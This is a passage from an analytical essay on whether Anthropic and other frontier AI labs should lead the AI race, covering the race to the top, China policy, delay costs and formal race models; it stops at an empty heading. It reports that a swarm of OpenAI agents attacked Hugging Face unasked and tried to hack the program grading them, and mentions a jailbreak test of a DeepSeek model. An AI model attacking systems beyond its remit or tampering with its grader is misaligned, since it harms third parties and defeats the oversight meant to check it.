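In his notes *Anthropic*, Matuschak found the 2023 document "awfully unpersuasive" because it hardly mentioned incentives. He thought the founders, funders and employees would all have strong reasons to go faster, and that the document didn't explain why other laboratories would pay attention to Anthropic's safety work. Amodei's answer to the second complaint is the race to the top. He means that other companies can adopt the safety techniques Anthropic publishes, that they will match its practices to compete for staff, and that its published analyses of risk help the public oversee the whole industry. He says he doesn't mean building safe AI faster than others can build unsafe AI.

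In his main example, which depends on that competition for staff, recruits tell other companies why they chose Anthropic. He says this works "almost without fail" once a few candidates have spoken up, and he compares it to Adam Smith's invisible hand. The mechanism is attractive because it requires no goodwill from the rival, which copies the practice to stop losing people.

The same feature limits the mechanism. A rival will copy a practice that recruits can see and care about if losing them would hurt it more than adopting the practice. It would probably publish a risk report for this reason, but it probably wouldn't hold back a finished model for six months while customers leave. thezvi also suspects that some candidates name a practice to seem a good cultural fit at Anthropic, which gives the rival a false idea of how much the practice matters to recruits. He thinks the results are usually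 good anyway. That seems right when the practice is a good one, but rivals could just as easily copy something that only sounds responsible.

His larger complaint is that Anthropic is racing towards superintelligence to gain influence over safety while also trying to start a "race to the top" on safety standards, and its rivals respond to both. He thinks this might be worthwhile if the safety standard were high enough, but he considers Anthropic's own standard woefully inadequate. He also points out that Amodei concedes the race to the top works for a company that isn't in the lead, so Anthropic could set its example from second place, or from a tie for first, and do less to speed everyone up.

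Amodei replies that a leader can do more to raise other firms' standards. That is probably true, since good researchers like to work on the best models, but the argument depends on how much more, and he gives no estimate. Anthropic once followed something closer to the second-place strategy. It trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022, kept it for safety research, and began to release it only when the public state of the art had come closer. It also said that it generally didn't publish capabilities research because it didn't want to speed up the field. Now it has the top-ranked model. The most plausible explanation is that it has to sell a very good model to pay for the next round of training. A careless firm has the same need, so this explains why Anthropic leads but doesn't show that its lead makes anyone safer.

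### Access to models and to governments

In 2023 Anthropic said that a major reason for its existence was the need to do safety research on frontier systems. It argued that some dangers might appear only in models close to human level, and that some safety methods, such as Constitutional AI, in which a model criticises and revises its own answers according to written principles, work only on large models. It also argued that researchers need to see how such methods change as models grow, and that if large models turn out to be very dangerous, people will want proof, which can come only from studying large models. In a footnote, it added that using someone else's model as a customer isn't enough, because retraining a model and doing interpretability research, which tries to work out what a network is computing, both require access to the inside of the model.

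This doesn't mean a safety researcher has to work for a market leader. Open-weight models allow both kinds of work. The best of them trail the leaders but are far more capable than anything Anthropic had when it wrote the footnote. Researchers could also negotiate deeper access to closed models. Anthropic can fairly reply that researchers can't rely on getting permission. thezvi reports that the firms have not given even embedded evaluators the full employee-like access they promised, partly to protect intellectual property. But then the obstacle is the firms' own secrecy, which is a poor reason to conclude that safety research must happen inside them.

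In *Against racing to AGI*, the philosophers Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) also argue that racing makes it harder to develop AI safely. They use a simple model from Joe Carlsmith, who writes about AI risk. Safety research raises the level of capability that a developer can handle safely, while ordinary AI research raises the level the developer has reached. Tests can warn that the second level is about to pass the first, but the warning is useful only if the developer can then stop. Racing makes stopping harder and leaves less time for study. If racing doubles the speed of development, a new model replaces each old one in half the time, and researchers learn less from each one.

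Amodei came close to accepting this in September 2026. He wrote that the 2023 proposals to pause AI had made little sense, because studying the risks of that year's models was like learning about human psychology from experiments on bacteria. He called today's models "an almost endless gold mine of insight". Both claims weaken the argument from access. If the 2023 models could teach researchers so little, Anthropic needed them less urgently at the time than it claimed, though its researchers may have built tools and teams that are useful now. And if researchers still have far more to learn from current models, they can do without next year's model for a while. The argument supports having access to the best existing models, but it is a much weaker reason for a company to hurry on to the next one.

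Building frontier models may also make governments more willing to listen to a company. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei recalls that for years it was hard to convince most policymakers that AI needed anything other than a laissez-faire approach. That April, Anthropic had given selected partners access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find software vulnerabilities and chain them together without human help. Mozilla used it to fix more security bugs in Firefox in a month than in all of 2025. Officials who had ignored forecasts could now see what a model had done, and Amodei says many policymakers have since become more open to acting.

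But Anthropic had to build the dangerous model to make the demonstration, and persuading people this way gets riskier as the models get stronger. Leading firms can also get a hearing without getting agreement. Altman, Musk and Hassabis all backed Amodei's September proposal, according to the newsletter writer Alberto, and President Trump rejected it, saying "whoever wins AI wins". If the most prominent people in the industry can't get a slowdown when they ask for one together, being at the frontier gives a firm less influence than premise 4 suggests. It may give more influence on smaller matters. Amodei says that Anthropic helped to pass transparency laws in California and New York.

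### Democracies must lead

Anthropic made the national argument at length in *2028* (May 2026). The paper starts from the idea that the political system that produces the most advanced AI will shape the rules for its use. Authoritarian governments have always needed many people to watch and punish the rest, and some of those people refuse orders. Powerful AI could remove that limit. It could also change the military balance within weeks, because a government can put a new model to use much faster than a new aircraft. Anthropic argues that if a Chinese laboratory had built something like Mythos Preview first, the Chinese Communist Party could have used it to break into critical American infrastructure.

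Anthropic also makes a safety argument for a large lead. It says that if Chinese and American laboratories are nearly level, firms will feel pressure to release models without proper precautions and governments will hesitate to regulate. It thinks Chinese laboratories already take fewer precautions. Only three of the top 13 had published any safety evaluation results as of 2025. In a US government test using a common method of bypassing safeguards, a model from the Chinese firm DeepSeek complied with 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for American models. Anthropic believes the United States and its allies could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months if they tightened controls on chips and stopped Chinese firms from copying American models.

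Even if all of this is correct, it is an argument for a country, not a company, to lead. After DeepSeek's rise, Amodei told Jordan Schneider in a *ChinaTalk* interview that three to five American companies could make frontier or near-frontier models. The United States would therefore keep its lead if any one of them closed. Anthropic could say that it adds to the national lead by speeding up the American frontier, but then it has to accept the acceleration, which is a drawback under premise 5.

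Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that a country should race, even for selfish reasons. They set out the usual case for racing as a prisoner's dilemma between two powers. The payoffs are made up, and only their order matters. If neither races, each gets 3. If one races alone, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. If both race, each gets 2. Racing is then the better choice whatever the other side does, because 4 is more than 3 and 2 is more than 0, although both sides would be better off if neither raced than if both did.

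They argue that the payoff for mutual racing is too high. Getting AI to do what its makers intend would address only one of the catastrophes they list. Whoever controlled the AI could still misuse it, a frightened rival could still start a war to prevent the other side from getting it first, and people could still gradually hand over so much to machines that they lost control of their institutions. AI might also help one nuclear power find another's submarines and missiles, which would tempt both to strike early. Treaties, laws and public debate could reduce these dangers, but they take time, which a race doesn't allow. The two philosophers therefore lower the payoff from 2 to 1. This makes the race look worse but doesn't change what either side should do, since 1 is still better than 0.

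The more important correction is to the payoff for winning. The case for racing assumes that the winner gets a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough power to dominate everyone else. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that a small lead may not be enough to secure that advantage, and that a rival who is falling behind can steal the leader's model or sabotage its data centres. If winning alone were worth, say, 2.5 instead of 4, and so less than mutual restraint, a country that expected its rival to show restraint would do best to show restraint too, though the two countries would still have to trust each other. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum concede that racing may be justified against an opponent who is certain to race, but they think such certainty is implausible and that each side can influence what the other does.

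So a lot depends on what China wants, and American companies are not neutral sources on that question. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces the story of a race back to the Chinese plan of 2017 that had worried Musk. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, warned senators questioning him about a user-data scandal that restricting American innovation in areas such as facial recognition would mean falling behind Chinese competitors. The day after attending Trump's inauguration in 2025, Alexandr Wang, who ran the data company Scale AI, bought a full-page newspaper advertisement telling the president that America must win "the AI War". The article accepts that some people who talk this way are sincere, but presents evidence that they misread China's priorities.

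Anthropic's position is more careful than Wang's. The company says that the word "race" wrongly suggests a finish line, and its main proposal is to limit China's supply of chips rather than remove limits on American firms. It cites an estimate that Huawei, China's main chip designer, will produce only 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026. An advantage that large should leave American firms room for caution. Scott Alexander's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, published on Astral Codex Ten, estimates that America has ten times China's computing power and that this gives it a lead of one or two years.

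Anthropic's account of how China keeps up also weakens the case for hurrying. Anthropic says Chinese laboratories have stayed close partly through distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on the answers of a better one. If that is true, each American advance also helps China advance, and slower American progress would leave China with less to copy. A newsletter essay, *America First*, makes a similar argument about open models from abroad and acknowledges that it is speculation. Chinese firms have talented researchers of their own, so a slower American frontier would not stop their progress. But the claim that "China will do it anyway" is less certain, and would take longer to come true, if China's progress depends partly on copying American models.

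The Chinese response to Amodei's September essay was hostile. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that he had asked Washington to deny China powerful chips and the machines for making them, and to act against smuggling and Chinese use of data centres abroad. The state-backed newspaper Global Times replied that the essay looked like a rational statement about safety but was really a "Cold War playbook", according to The Straits Times' *China's Global Times blasts Anthropic's calls to slow AI* (2026). It accused Amodei of wanting to strangle Chinese AI first, widen the gap, and only then negotiate a slowdown, according to La Opinión's *Medio oficial chino acusa a EE.UU* (2026). Global Times also said that excluding China would make a loss of control over AI more likely. China's foreign ministry called his warning fearmongering, according to The News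 International's *China hits back at Anthropic CEO's AI slowdown call* (2026).

A Chinese state newspaper has obvious reasons to attack export controls, but it describes the order of events in the plan fairly accurately. Anthropic says that the prospects for talks with China are best when America has a large advantage. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* had used the same phrase about his June essay before the newspaper did. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University in Beijing suspects a commercial motive and connects Amodei's position with the pressure that cheap Chinese open models put on his company, according to CoinGape's *China Slams Anthropic CEO's AI Slowdown Plan as "Cold War Playbook"*. That pressure is real, but it isn't evidence for or against the wisdom of the controls.

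It is unclear whether a government would let foreigners verify its AI programme while they are trying to cripple it. Anthropic thinks weakness will make China more willing to negotiate, while the Global Times implies it will make China less willing. A little evidence supports Anthropic, since the two governments agreed in September on a hotline for reporting AI incidents while the export controls were in force. But a mutual limit on development would be a much larger commitment. thezvi's *On The Adolescence of Technology* supports the controls but not Amodei's adversarial way of talking about China, which seems a sensible middle position.

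### What delay would cost

Amodei's father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later, and Amodei survived a cancer that would have been untreatable fifty years ago. He believes AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years. If he is even partly right, a very large number of people will die because of each year of delay, and they will not benefit from a safer transition later. Critics who assume caution does no harm tend to ignore these deaths.

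But delay can also be worthwhile. Suppose that AI would bring equal benefits in each of the next 50 years, and that a catastrophe at the start would destroy them all. Starting a year late would lose 2 per cent of the total, so waiting would be worthwhile if it cut the chance of catastrophe by more than about two percentage points. Amodei thinks that a year or two, well used, could "greatly reduce" the risk. On those assumptions, his view favours delay quite strongly, and he said so in September.

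Slower progress at the frontier also need not delay cures by the same amount. In his June essay Amodei notes that a new drug typically takes seven or eight years to get through the regulatory process in America and Europe, and he expects AI to overload that process unless governments reform it. Doctors and scientists could meanwhile go on using existing models. The AI Now Institute complains that AGI's promoters seldom explain how it will solve the problems they say it will. For example, Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, has defended the climate impact of data centres by arguing that people are unlikely to solve climate change without AI.

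This argument for leading is hard to combine with the others, because a firm brings the benefits forward only if it makes AI arrive sooner. A defender can't answer worries about risk by saying that Anthropic hardly speeds up the field, and then say that patients will die without the speed it adds. The same general-purpose models produce both the medical benefits and the dangers, so it is also hard to argue that Anthropic speeds up the benefits more than the dangers.

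### Where the leaders contradict one another

Altman, Hassabis, Zuckerberg and Musk have all given reasons why their own firms should lead, and those reasons conflict. Altman now says that competition between many companies protects the public from any one of them, which would make even a single well-meaning custodian part of the danger. Hassabis spent years trying to put AGI under a special board, then decided he could do more by earning trust inside Google. If he was right to want careful people in charge of one project, OpenAI made things worse by competing with it. Musk has usually argued that somebody else is untrustworthy, first Google and DeepMind and later OpenAI. That argument would justify almost any number of new laboratories, each of them adding to the race.

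The firms also disagree about whether AI is safer when models are spread widely or guarded. CoinGape reports that Meta opposes limits on open-weight models. Anthropic objects that once a developer has published a model's weights, anyone can strip out its safeguards. It would be hard for one company to control AI under Meta's policy, and hard for a terrorist to obtain it under Anthropic's. Both aims are worthwhile, but a government can't adopt both policies.

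Almost everyone who argues for leading cites China, but they use it to support nearly opposite policies. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that Altman and Amodei have both said a more democratic world depends on democratic countries reaching AGI first. OpenAI used the competition with China to argue against certain regulations, including rules on copyrighted training material, and Zuckerberg had used it in much the same way in 2018. Amodei uses it to argue for export controls, and says America is far enough ahead that it can have safety rules at home.

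Each of these theories suits the firm whose leader holds it. Altman praised competition when his firm was challenging Google, and Zuckerberg's company, which does not have a top-ranked model, wants weights to circulate freely. This looks like motivated reasoning, but the beliefs could also have come first, since someone who already favoured open publication would naturally run a company that practised it. The leaders all think their own firms should be at the front, but they disagree about what makes that safe, so no common expert view supports the leadership claim.

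### What the call for pacing changes

In September 2026, Amodei gave two reasons for changing his mind about the speed of AI development. First, he wrote, AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because AI systems were helping to build their successors. Second, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without being asked to, and had tried to hack the program that was grading them. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over much of the internet. He proposed three steps: companies admit embedded evaluators, democratic countries coordinate limits on the pace of AI, and those countries then seek an agreement with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else.

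This removes part of the old argument. In 2023 Anthropic described rapid progress as a trend to prepare for, and Amodei now describes it as something that companies and governments can regulate between them. According to Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, a country that races refuses to slow itself down and tries to slow its competitors. Amodei has dropped the refusal to slow down but still supports slowing competitors. In his argument, a lead is now valuable because it gives time for safety work, not just because it keeps a careful firm or country in front.

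America's lead may be too short for the slowdown Amodei wants. He would like an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability, but he puts the American lead over China at no more than six to twelve months. America could not slow down that much and stay ahead unless China slowed down as well, whether by agreement, for lack of chips or because it had less to copy. This helps explain why he combines a plan for restraint with export controls, and why people in Beijing read the plan as an attack.

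Anthropic would also give up less under coordinated pacing than under the second-place strategy. Amodei says pacing would give companies time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage", so the leading firms would keep their lead if everyone slowed down together. He still believes the world is safer with Anthropic in it, that leading gives the company more influence, and that democracies must not fall behind. He still calls a full pause "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build AI first, the benefits are great, and he thinks AI can be built safely.

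thezvi suggests a good way to find out how much the first of those reasons matters. Amodei could say whether he would want an indefinite pause if every relevant country, including China, took part. Such a pause might be impossible to arrange, but the answer would separate his fear of China from his other reasons for going on. thezvi presumes that Amodei would still say no. If so, the case for continuing depends less on China than on the size of the benefits and on his confidence that Anthropic can build superintelligence safely, for which the company's own head of alignment science says it does not yet have a plan.

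## What formal models of AI races imply

Amodei's test of the leadership claim is whether total risk is lower with Anthropic than without it. People who argue about this usually list the benefits and the costs without putting them on a common scale. A simple sum does so, though only as an illustration:

risk avoided by entering = p × (r_other − r_self) + i − a

Here p is the chance that the new firm displaces a less careful leader, r_other is the chance of catastrophe under that leader, and r_self is the chance of catastrophe under the new firm. The reduction in risk from rivals imitating the new firm's safety practices is i, and the risk the new firm adds by speeding everyone up is a. The sum assumes premise 1, since it has no term for nobody building the AI, and it omits the question of accountable power in premise 6.

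Suppose, using invented numbers, that p is 0.25, the two risks are 20 per cent and 12 per cent, imitation removes 1.5 percentage points and acceleration adds 3. The chance of displacing the other leader lowers the risk of catastrophe by 2 points (a quarter of 8), and imitation brings the reduction to 3.5. Acceleration adds back 3, so entering lowers the risk by half a point overall. If acceleration added 3.5 points, entering would leave the risk unchanged.

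Cutting the chance of catastrophe by half a point matters a lot, but small changes in the assumptions turn the reduction into an increase. If the chance of displacing the other leader is 15 per cent instead of 25, entering adds 0.3 points of risk. If the firm's own risk is 15 per cent instead of 12, entering adds 0.25 points. If the displaced leader would have carried a risk of 16 per cent, because it was another established company rather than a reckless one, entering adds half a point. Nobody can estimate any of these numbers to within a few points, so a founder could not tell from this calculation whether to enter.

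The terms also affect one another. A firm improves its chance of leading by building better models sooner, which adds to the acceleration. r_self also changes if competition affects how careful the firm can be.

### Racing to the Precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a paper from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, models that pressure. In the model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between zero and a maximum µ, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with a probability equal to the team's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster.

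A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI works, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The solution is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team could do better by changing only its own.

In the simplest case, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Cutting safety by a small amount raises a team's chance of winning by that amount divided by µ, and winning instead of losing is worth the safety level times e. But the cut also makes disaster more likely if the team wins, which happens one time in n with n teams. The gain and the loss balance when the safety level is µ/(e × n), capped at 1. If µ and e are both 1, two teams each choose a safety level of 1/2, and five teams each choose 1/5.

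If every team knows every capability, the most capable team always wins, and its safety level is its lead over the runner-up divided by e. A leader 0.1 ahead of a bitter rival (e = 1) takes a tenth of full precautions. If each team knows only its own capability, the less capable teams take the fewest precautions. The table gives the chance of disaster from the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues, with µ set at 2.

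| What teams know | Two teams, e = 1 | Five teams, e = 1 | Two teams, e = 0.5 | Five teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
| Only their own | 33% | 67% | 19% | 44% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 23% | 45% |

In the table, adding teams raises the risk except when teams know only their own capability and skill matters much more than corner-cutting. With µ at 10 and e at 1, the chance of disaster is 1.3 per cent with two teams and 0.5 per cent with five, because the winner is less likely to be weak and desperate when more teams compete.

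This model can't be used to test premise 3 directly, because no team in it is more careful by nature than any other. It shows how identical teams become careless because of their situation. In the founders' letters, Sutskever and Brockman feared that Hassabis could create an "AGI dictatorship". Anyone who believes that about a rival has an e close to 1 and will accept more danger to stop the rival from winning. Believing the leadership claim can therefore make a firm less safe, even if the belief about the rival is correct.

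Armstrong and colleagues recommend building trust, sharing discoveries and merging projects. OpenAI once promised a merger of this kind, in which it would stop competing with a rival and assist it, but has abandoned that promise. Their formula for a race in which teams know each other's capabilities also gives some support to Anthropic's case for a wide American lead, since a team that is further ahead takes more precautions. But this applies to any leading team, and the lead disappears if a newcomer catches up.

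### Why firms keep racing, and when they might slow down

Recent economic models reach similar conclusions about the number of firms. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. When there are more firms, more of the industry's resources go to speed, so AGI comes sooner and is more likely to end in disaster. Above a critical number, firms race even though reaching AGI has negative expected value for them. Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it took part, so firms "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins" (UChicago Harris 2026).

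That is very close to the counterfactual argument. It also explains how a company can sincerely ask for regulation while spending billions on the race, since a rule that bound every company would relieve the pressure to race.

A firm in this model can also slow its rivals by credibly committing to caution. This resembles the race to the top, but the rivals slow down because they have less to fear from the cautious firm, rather than because they want to keep recruits. It's hard to see how a firm could make that commitment while insisting that it has to stay at the frontier.

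Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, ask when two firms that care only about profit would pace themselves without government help. Safety knowledge advances at a fixed rate, while each firm can change its speed at any moment. Whenever the leading firm's capability is ahead of safety, a disaster may strike and end both firms' profits, and the danger does not fall as the gap widens. If the danger is low, the firms can't sustain pacing. If it is high, they can sustain pacing, but not a race in which both go at full speed whatever happens. At intermediate levels of danger, either outcome can last, depending on what each firm expects the other to do.

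The boundaries depend on three quantities: how fast safety advances as a fraction of the firms' top speed (g), how strongly a firm's own progress raises its profits (α), and how strongly its rival's progress lowers them (β). Pacing becomes possible when the hazard reaches (1 − g)(α − β), and permanent racing stops being an equilibrium above (1 − g)α. In one worked example, the boundaries are 0.5 and 1, and the hazard is 0.9. If the rival always races, a leader that slows down until the rival catches up gets a payoff of 0.3396, compared with 0.3448 for racing at once. Slowing down reduces the leader's payoff by about 1.5 per cent, so it races.

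In this model, the firms hold back because they fear a shared disaster, so they don't need good motives, but they do need to see each other's progress. If a new AI system stays hidden for a while before deployment, a firm that cheats can build a bigger lead before the other reacts, which makes pacing harder to sustain. Armstrong and colleagues found that information made races more dangerous, but teams in their model choose only once, so a leader can use the information only to judge how close its rival is. AI firms release new systems every few months and can respond to one another, so the later model is probably the better guide to whether embedded evaluators would help.

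### When well-meaning people each decide alone

Too many people might start AI companies even if none of them cared about money or distrusted the others. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes several people who want only the common good, each of whom could take a step that affects everyone. Each person separately estimates whether the step would do more good than harm, and takes it if they think it would. If the step is harmful, it takes only one person who wrongly thinks otherwise to cause the harm, so the most optimistic person effectively decides for everyone.

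Suppose five people each have a 20 per cent chance of wrongly judging a harmful step safe, and their errors are independent. The chance that all five hold back is 0.8^5, or about 33 per cent, so the chance that at least one acts is about 67 per cent. With ten people, it rises to about 89 per cent. In general, the chance that at least one acts is 1 − (1 − q)^N, where q is each person's chance of error and N is the number of people.

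One of the paper's historical examples closely resembles the argument for building AI. In 1939 the physicist Joseph Rotblat realised that uranium fission could produce an explosion of unprecedented power, and he vowed to tell nobody. When war broke out, he decided that the Germans were probably working on a bomb, so he confided in colleagues and started Britain's atomic bomb project. He later left the Manhattan Project after concluding that he had overestimated the German threat.

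Bostrom and colleagues suggest that people in this position ask what the step would be worth if everyone else who could take it had decided against it. In their example, someone who is the only person able to act should go ahead if the estimated value is above zero, but with four possible actors the estimate should be above 1, the size of the typical error. A person thinking of founding an AI laboratory would have to ask why other able people with the same worries had stayed out. People can also agree to decide together, as American microbiologists did in 1974 when they suspended some genetic engineering experiments until a conference could settle the safety rules.

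The theory assumes that the value of the step doesn't depend on who takes it, which contradicts premise 3. A founder can reply that other people's laboratories would be harmful and this one would not, but founders also have to estimate how careful they are, and those who overestimate it most are the most likely to go ahead. A better objection is that the errors aren't independent, because several AI founders worked together and relied on the same arguments. If they all shared exactly the same error, the chance in the example would stay at 20 per cent however many founders there were.

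Bostrom and colleagues also admit that history doesn't clearly favour conformity, because mavericks and whistleblowers have done a lot of good, but they suggest that successes may simply be more memorable than failures. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* makes this concession the centre of its reply. The curse matters most when a mistake is hard to undo, as with founding a frontier laboratory, since closing it later would not reverse the acceleration. The curse also applies when an agreement needs everyone, because one dissenter can spoil it, so a single overconfident firm could wreck a voluntary slowdown.

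### A model with numbers

Gan (2026), an economist at Texas A&M University, tries to work out how much faster competing laboratories go than they would under a common rule. He released the paper, *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, in November. He used Anthropic's Claude to derive and check the algebra and to write the simulation code, and says he checked all of its output.

The model covers a "takeoff period", which begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each laboratory's computing power doubles every six months. Gan fixes the share for safety research at 5 per cent, and each laboratory chooses how to divide the rest between customers and capability research. Quadrupling the computing power for capability research doubles its pace. Better models also speed it up, and by the end of the period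 the same computing power produces progress ten times as fast as at the start.

Using a capable model adds risk every month, and training a stronger one adds risk with each increase in capability. Safety knowledge reduces both risks. A year of safety research at the normal rate cuts the risk at every later level of capability to about 36 per cent of what it would have been. Going slower therefore means more safety knowledge at each level, but also more months of risk from the models in use.

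In Gan's model, a catastrophe caused by any laboratory wipes out the final stakes of all of them. If there is no catastrophe, each laboratory keeps a business of a given value, and one also wins a commercial prize. Arriving early improves the odds of winning the prize. In Gan's main case, a laboratory a year ahead of two evenly matched rivals wins it 55 per cent of the time, compared with a third if all three are level.

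Gan then asks how large a cut in danger a laboratory would demand before accepting one more month of delay. Under a common rule the answer is 0.25 per cent, the monthly cost of waiting for the money. A racing laboratory demands more because it ignores how its speed affects its rivals' stakes, and because a month's delay reduces its chance of winning the prize. Its threshold is N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π, where N is the number of laboratories, r the monthly cost of waiting, κ the advantage of arriving early, and π the prize's share of the industry's final value. With three laboratories, r at 0.25 per cent, κ at 0.075 and π at a half, the threshold is about 8.3 per cent, or 33 times the threshold under a common rule.

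| Scenario | Computing used for capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three racing laboratories | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Three laboratories, prize unaffected by speed | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule, at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Two racing laboratories | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
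| Four or five racing laboratories | 95% | 15 months | 81% |

Gan's model calculates the 69 months from inputs that include the 18 months. Gan took the 18 months and the 75 per cent risk from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, whose figures are judgements rather than measurements. He also assumed that racing laboratories put half their computing into capability research, and chose the value of κ that would make them do so. The model therefore can't be evidence that a race would last 18 months.

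Gan also models a rule requiring every laboratory to put 25 per cent of its computing into safety instead of 5 per cent. The laboratories respond by racing harder, using all of the remaining 75 per cent for capability research, but the chance of catastrophe still falls from 75 to 53.6 per cent. With a common rule on speed as well, it would be 4.1 per cent. In this model, if Anthropic's race to the top could persuade every rival to multiply its safety research by five, the risk would fall by 21.4 points, far more than the 1.5 points in the illustrative sum. Most of the danger would remain, because copying safety practices doesn't remove the reward for speed. Gan applies the same reasoning to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed in September 2026. The accord provides for controls and audits but sets no limit on speed.

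One of his propositions is that each additional laboratory makes the others race harder, because there is one more rival to take the prize from and each laboratory takes into account a smaller share of the total danger. The threshold for accepting a month's delay is 5.0 per cent with two laboratories, 8.3 with three and 10.6 with four. This assumes that the industry's danger at a given speed doesn't depend on the number of laboratories. If each new laboratory adds its own danger, the others may slow down a little, but the total risk rose with each added laboratory in every case he calculated, from one laboratory to five.

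Another of Gan's propositions is that ideal open source would slow every laboratory to the pace of the common rule. If all laboratories published their capability findings at once, none could get ahead, and each would bear all the danger its own research added. Releasing a model's weights, as Meta has done, shares much less than this. Real releases come late and leave things out, and foreign rivals can read them. Gan also treats catastrophe as loss of control, so his result doesn't address Anthropic's objection that criminals could misuse an open model.

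Gan finds that one laboratory's restraint achieves much less than a common rule. If one of the three adopts the common-rule pace alone, the other two cut their research share from 50 to 35 per cent, and the risk falls only to 57 per cent, compared with 6 per cent under the common rule. Gan doesn't compare this with having no third laboratory, but his figures allow a rough comparison, since the risk with only two racing laboratories is 53 per cent. A third laboratory that almost stops its capability research therefore leaves the world no safer than if it did not exist, and one that cuts its research share only to 10 per cent leaves a risk of 68 per cent. However, the model omits the benefits that Anthropic claims, because the third laboratory has no way to share safety discoveries or persuade a government.

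### Fewer leaders, or one rule for all of them

In all three models that vary the number of competitors, having fewer is generally better. Their agreement is some evidence for the worry about acceleration in premise 5, but not three independent pieces of evidence, because each model assumes a large reward for being first and a trade-off between speed and safety. The models also assume that all competitors are equally careful. They are therefore evidence against adding another ordinary firm, and a firm that claims to be exceptionally careful would have to show that it is. None of the models includes the danger of one or two firms becoming too powerful to check, so they can't justify a monopoly.

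The case for a common rule depends less on the number of firms. In Gan's model, a binding rule on speed does far more for safety than either one firm's restraint or a large increase in safety research. Fudenberg and Koh are more hopeful about voluntary pacing because the firms in their model can observe and respond to each other, whereas Gan's firms choose a fixed research share for the whole period. Both results support Amodei's call for coordination more than they support Anthropic's place in the lead. If being at the frontier helps a firm obtain a common rule, pursuing one may be the best use of its position.

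The sizes of Gan's effects depend heavily on his fitted and assumed numbers. If the risk at full speed is 25 per cent instead of 75, a common rule still lowers it to about 4 per cent, but the improvement is 21 points instead of 69. His claim that the commercial prize causes most of the problem also has less support at the lower risk level. Removing the prize's reward for speed closes 91 per cent of the gap between racing and the common rule if it is the first change, but only 39 per cent if each laboratory already counts all the danger it creates. The average of these two figures is 65 per cent, and at the lower risk level it falls to 44. If the prize were a quarter of the industry's final value instead of half, the risk from racing would be 49 per cent.

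The 69-month figure changes less, staying between 63 and 84 months when Gan varies the full-speed takeoff from 9 to 36 months. But it is the pace that would suit the laboratories' own long-term interests, not an estimate of the best delay for the world, because he leaves out customers, patients waiting for cures, and everyone else who would die in a catastrophe.

The most important assumption is that extra time makes AI safer. If safety research yielded nothing useful, slowing down would only prolong exposure to risk. In Gan's model, racing laboratories would then not slow down, and a common rule would not require them to. The case for pacing therefore depends on researchers learning enough in the extra time to justify the longer exposure.

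Another limitation, which Gan leaves out, is that a rule for American laboratories doesn't bind Chinese ones. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) that China does not yet seem bent on racing to superintelligence and that the United States should avoid provoking it. If they are right, America would lose less of its lead under a domestic rule than opponents of the rule fear. Otherwise, China would have to slow down too, as under Amodei's plan.

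Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that adding a cautious public project to the race can still lower the risk under some conditions, partly because private competitors respond by becoming more cautious. But a government could pay for such a project even if the project never won the race. When a company has to win customers to buy its next round of chips, its rivals have less reason to believe that it will hold back.

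## How belief in the mission is sustained inside the firms

A laboratory, which formal models treat as a single player, consists of thousands of people, most of whom could find work elsewhere. The firm can act on the leadership claim only while enough of them go along with it. There are four likely reasons why they do. The firm may hire believers and lose doubters (selection). New staff may absorb the belief from leaders and colleagues (socialisation). Staff may own shares that make the belief convenient. Or they may have debated the claim openly and found it convincing. Any of these could produce sincere agreement, so we can't infer from the staff's sincerity which reasons apply.

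Staff can believe that AI might kill everyone without believing that their employer should build it. Most public testimony from inside the firms is about the danger, and much less is about the claim that these firms should lead.

### Who joins and who leaves

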